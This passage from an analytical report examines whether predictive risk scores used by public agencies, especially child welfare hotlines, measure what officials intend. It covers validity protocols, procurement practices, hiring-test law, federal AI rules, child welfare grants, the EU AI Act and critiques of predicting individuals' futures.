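Researchers, journalists and campaigners carried out most of the checks described so far, often years after an agency had started using the scores. Coston and colleagues want agencies to examine validity themselves before they build or buy a model. They criticize checklists of steps that a team must complete before releasing a model, because such lists are written on the assumption that the team will release it. Their own protocol starts with the question of whether a model is appropriate for the decision at all.

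### A protocol for hotline screening

The protocol has five parts. The table lists questions from each part, with short answers for a child welfare hotline condensed from the paper's sample answers.

| Part | Questions | Answer for a hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Task and constructs | What is the decision, and when does it succeed? | Whether to send an investigator. Closing a report succeeds if the child is not at risk of harm or neglect. |
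| Construct validity | What would you ask an oracle? Which recorded outcomes come closest? | "Will the child suffer harm or neglect in the next year?" The records contain repeat calls, which some families attract whatever the risk, and removals, which can only follow an investigation. |
| Internal validity | Which inputs plausibly affect the risk? | An earlier finding of neglect may raise it. Regular care by a grandmother may lower it. |
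| External validity | How do the people in the data differ from those the agency will score? | Most of the data predate a law that requires teachers and coaches to report. |
| Trade-offs | What will the model add? | A summary of records that screeners have no time to read in full. |

The oracle question asks people what they want to know before they look at what the database contains. They then list the recorded outcomes, note which of their goals each outcome leaves out, and identify the families for whom that outcome is likely to differ most from the oracle's answer. For removals, those would include families officials rarely see.

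Screeners should add "if we do not investigate" to the sample question about whether the child will suffer harm, and then ask the same question with "if we investigate". Suppose the oracle answers that Ana will be hurt either way, Ben will be hurt only if the county does not investigate, and Cara will be safe either way. The answer to the first question is yes for both Ana and Ben. The answers to the second show that an investigation will protect Ben, while Ana needs some other kind of help.

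In their protocol, Coston and colleagues use "internal validity" to mean that each input has a defensible causal link to the outcome. Researchers normally use the term to mean that a study's conclusions hold for the people and conditions it examined. Respondents to the protocol have to supply evidence of the causal link for every input, and a model like the second version of the AFST would require this for 126 inputs.

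After considering the trade-offs, an agency may also decide against using prediction. If the main benefit is a summary of long records, software could provide that without a score, a possibility the Colorado trial left open.

Coston and colleagues expect developers, managers, procurement staff, frontline workers and community members to answer the questions together. An agency could publish the answers, or submit them to an independent board like those that review research on human subjects. Coston and colleagues warn that such a board's decisions might vary with its members' biases.

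The protocol is a sketch that its creators did not test with an agency, and they left the detailed questions for later work with practitioners and affected communities. They say that completing the protocol would not be enough to justify a model, and that agencies should repeat it as conditions change.

### Later tools and an earlier audit framework

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues designed the Situate AI Guidebook (2024) for practitioners, working with people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups. It contains questions for an agency to discuss before it commits to a project. They cover the system's goals and intended use, its social and legal effects, its data and modeling, and how the organization will govern it. Designing the questions with agencies makes them more likely to fit how agencies work, but it doesn't ensure that the answers will lead an agency to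 drop a bad project.

The same researchers also interviewed 16 people who make decisions about AI in public agencies and found legal, social and organizational barriers to involving frontline workers and affected communities. These barriers are a problem for any protocol that relies on those groups, because they often know things about a label that analysts do not, such as how often feuding parents report each other.

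In 2020, Raji and colleagues proposed a broader method, an internal audit framework called SMACTR. It takes a company's own auditors through five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Coston and colleagues object that SMACTR does not focus on validity and may cost too much for a small public analytics team. Auditors could easily fix the first problem by asking the oracle question during scoping, when they review the system's intended use. Otherwise, they could complete all the later stages while treating removal as the true outcome.

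Governments' own assessment forms had similar gaps. Canada made algorithmic impact assessments compulsory for government agencies in 2019, and Coston and colleagues argue that a thorough assessment would probably have to cover validity. They found that the UK government's Data Ethics Framework included questions about bias in the data but did not cover proxy outcomes.

### Buying a system

Many agencies never choose a label because they buy a finished product. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves. They bought them through the same procedures that governments use for pencils and school buses.

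Whether a purchase goes through the usual reviews depends heavily on its price. Purchases below a certain cost can avoid review, so employees can acquire free or cheap AI tools without it. But price is a poor guide to the harm a tool can do. A vendor could offer a risk score as a free trial, and a city could start acting on it before anyone had asked what it predicts.

Johnson and colleagues identify three problems that cities have not solved. Vendors know much more about their products than cities do, cities struggle to demand more from vendors, and it is unclear who should oversee a system after the purchase. A contract that helped a city check validity would require the vendor to disclose the label and to score a set of past cases. The city could then compare those scores with evidence that the vendor had not used.

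The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. Small governments probably have less expertise and bargaining power, so the study may understate the difficulty.

### Hiring tests

Among legal rules, employment law most clearly requires evidence of validity. In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which require employers to justify a test with such evidence if it has an adverse impact on a group. Regulators generally judge adverse impact by the same 80 percent threshold used in audits of hiring software. The employer can show that scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work, or that it measures a construct the job requires. Advertising, testimonials and the test's reputation do not count as evidence of validity.

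The Guidelines also address some problems that later appeared in risk models. Employers have to keep test scores from influencing the performance ratings they use to check the test, and have to consider whether another procedure would be about as valid with less adverse impact. Under a similar rule, Allegheny County would have had to explain why the AFST used juvenile probation records, which added almost nothing to the AUC and were much more common in Black households than in others.

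Employers have a duty to validate a hiring test only when it has an adverse impact, so they can legally use a test that doesn't predict job performance if every group passes at the same rate. Federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on adverse impact alone. Rejected applicants can still bring such cases themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order could not repeal.

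### Federal agencies' own systems

Johnson and colleagues note that the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's governance requirements for federal agencies' use of AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget replaced them with memorandum M-25-21. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

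Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment. It also has to monitor the system, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, though their chief AI officers can waive individual requirements.

The impact assessment must address whether the data are suitable for the purpose, so officials can use it to question the label. But unlike the hiring guidelines, the memorandum does not specify kinds of validity evidence, so an agency could respond with ordinary accuracy figures. The memorandum also covers only federal agencies' own use of AI, so it does not apply to a county hotline.

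### Federal grants for child welfare models

The federal government is encouraging child welfare agencies to adopt predictive models. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), describes the forms that caseworkers fill in by hand as slow, error-prone and minimally accurate, and predictive models as more accurate and more consistent.

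In May 2026, ACF (2026) announced $6 million to help state, territorial and tribal agencies try such models. It said flagging high-risk cases would ensure that "children who truly need placement receive it quickly". That reasoning is circular if a model is trained to predict placement, because it will flag the kinds of children officials have usually placed, whether or not those children needed placement.

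ACF also wants to expand to whole states what counties have tested, which makes external validity important.

The Children's Bureau, part of ACF, planned ten three-year awards of $400,000 to $600,000 in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). Reviewers could give an application up to 120 points. Validation appears in one of twelve items that share 25 of those points, which covers whether the agency is prepared for "evaluation, testing, validation, and performance measurement". If the items counted equally, this one would be worth about 2 points. An agency could earn 10 points for joining A Home for Every Child, a federal foster care initiative, or stating that it intended to.

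None of the scoring criteria covers which outcome the model is trained to predict, or how that outcome relates to harm. The Bureau requires agencies to recalibrate their models and review their risk thresholds. Both are useful, but a county can recalibrate a model perfectly against removals without learning anything about danger to children.

The rules on testing for group differences are unclear. The Bureau wants applicants with experience in equity issues and "bias mitigation", but it prohibits, as far as the law allows, spending grant money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. An agency could reasonably wonder whether it may use the money to compare error rates by race.

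The grants went to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, according to OFA Peer TA, a federal site for welfare agencies. Nebraska plans a single platform to support decisions about intervention, placement, reunification and ongoing services, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*. Each kind of decision needs its own oracle question. For example, a caseworker deciding whether to send a child home wants to know how safe the child would be after returning, which a prediction of removal made at the time of a hotline call does not estimate.

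The Children's Bureau has also issued guidance on paying for predictive analytics as part of agencies' case management systems. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes the guidance as encouraging agencies to consider responsible use. Mathematica, a research firm that helps agencies with such projects, says that validation should cover a model's performance, calibration, stability, differences between subgroups, and usability. The invented clinic model could do well on these criteria if the agency tested it against removals. Mathematica warns that a technically strong model can fail if an agency uses it for the wrong problem, but validation itself should include a check for that.

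An older guide for officials, ASPE's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, lists model validation and model accuracy as separate issues to consider. The distinction is sound, but the guide only suggests questions and does not require any checks.

### Public benefits under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The company or agency that develops such a system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. The developer must also describe in the technical documentation what the system optimizes for. Public bodies that use the system must assess its effects on fundamental rights.

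The Act's closest provision to construct validity requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". The developer of a fraud model would have to write down, for example, that a refused claim represents fraud. Had the Act applied in the UK, this would have made some of DWP's conflicting descriptions harder to sustain. But the Act does not prescribe a test of the assumption, so a developer could still report accuracy against refusals.

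These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

The table compares what each set of rules demands.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main demand | Evidence that the label reflects the intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Employers whose tests have an adverse impact | A validity study | Required: performance measures must reflect important parts of the job |
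| Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Testing, an impact assessment and monitoring | Not explicitly required, but relevant to the assessment |
| Children's Bureau grants | Ten recipients | Plans for testing, validation and recalibration | Not mentioned in the scoring criteria |
| EU AI Act | Developers and public bodies | Accuracy, documentation and a rights assessment | Assumptions must be stated, with no set test |

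### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Some critics would still object if every agency had to produce evidence of validity. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) opposes all systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. This category includes the AFST but not the VI-SPDAT or Robodebt, which did not use machine learning.

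They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences for closer study. They then raised seven objections to each. A validity check helps with some of these objections more than others.

| Objection | What a validity check can contribute |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | An estimate of risk without action, though the benefit of acting needs a trial |
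| The label differs from what people care about | A comparison with independent evidence |
| The training data differ from the cases scored | Tests on current cases |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A measure of accuracy, but no standard for how much is enough |
| Performance differs between groups | Better estimates of the errors, but no way to choose between definitions of fairness |
| People cannot effectively contest decisions | Very little |
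| People change their behavior to get a better score | Repeated checks after deployment |

Wang and colleagues argue that officials should treat any such system as illegitimate until its developers justify it. The public has accepted these systems because developers claim that they are accurate, fair and efficient. To be legitimate, a system must at least live up to those claims. The seven problems undermine them, and new systems will probably have the same problems because they arise from the ordinary steps of building a predictive model. At present, outsiders have to prove harm. Oregon, for example, abandoned a tool similar to the AFST after critics had published evidence against the original.

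Much of the argument depends on the claim that all seven problems affect all eight systems. For 34 of the 56 combinations, the evidence is only partial, coming from a closely related system or from the researchers' own analysis. For the AFST, they report concrete evidence of every problem except the limits to prediction. More importantly, the researchers record whether a problem exists but not how large it is, so a label with a few random errors would receive the same mark as one as bad as the clinic model's. The study is therefore a good reason to make developers answer the objections, but a weaker reason to expect that none of them can.

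The objection about decisions is the hardest to avoid. Some economists have argued that certain policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues found no real application like this. A hotline isn't one, since an investigation is meant to change what happens to the child.

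### Whether a validity check answers the objection

To overcome the presumption, a developer would need evidence of validity, among other things. Wang and colleagues publish 27 questions for developers and critics, with two to five on each problem, and several cover the same ground as the protocol. The two groups' positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Coston and colleagues place their own work in the tradition of refusing technology and intend some agencies to finish the protocol by deciding not to build. The main difference is that a developer with poor answers may not proceed under Wang and colleagues' proposal, while the protocol is binding only if an agency or a review board makes it so.

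Without that force, a check can make a weak system look sound. DWP found little cause for concern about discrimination in its model for benefit advances, but it had checked the model against refusals instead of fraud. When an agency calls its model "validated", the public can't tell whether it tested the model against harm or only against its own past decisions. Agencies could reduce this risk by publishing the outcome they tested against and stating in advance what result would make them abandon the model.

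Wang and colleagues demand more evidence from public agencies than from private firms, and more for decisions that have severe consequences, impose burdens or leave people no alternative. A child welfare investigation, which meets all of these conditions, therefore needs more evidence than a vacation advertisement aimed at people predicted to travel soon, which meets none.

### Applying the same test to people

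Defenders of predictive models can reply that human judgment has never passed a validity check either. Wang and colleagues themselves describe it as noisy, costly and biased, and say that agencies rarely test the rules they write. The Children's Bureau adds that workers who rely on professional judgment alone are prone to error, especially where staff turnover and caseloads are high. If a county must show that a score reflects danger to children, it is reasonable to require the same evidence for its screeners' decisions.

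The California comparison of a model with a manual form used only outcomes from the child protection system, which gives an advantage to a model trained on such an outcome. A fair comparison would judge both the model and the form by an outcome from outside the agency.

Selective labels also make it hard to compare a model's decisions with those of screeners. Suppose screeners closed 500 of 1,000 reports, and a model would also have closed 500, but only 350 reports are in both groups. Hospital records can show how many children were hurt after the 150 reports that only the screeners closed. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the county had closed the 150 that only the model would have closed, because it investigated those families. The county would need random assignment, or assumptions about the missing outcomes, to judge whether the screeners or the model made better choices.

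Even with equal evidence about models and screeners, a county can drop a model that fails the test, but it has to keep answering the hotline even though its screeners make mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want to add a model. But if the Colorado tool really reduced injuries, other counties that wait for more evidence are allowing some injuries to children that they could have prevented.

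Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. Their alternatives include simple priority categories and partial lotteries, in which an agency chooses at random among people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery could work better for allocating scarce housing than for screening hotline reports, because screeners cannot leave a child in obvious danger to chance. A county could still use one to choose which borderline reports to investigate when it lacks the staff to investigate them all, and the results would supply some of the outcomes missing from its records.
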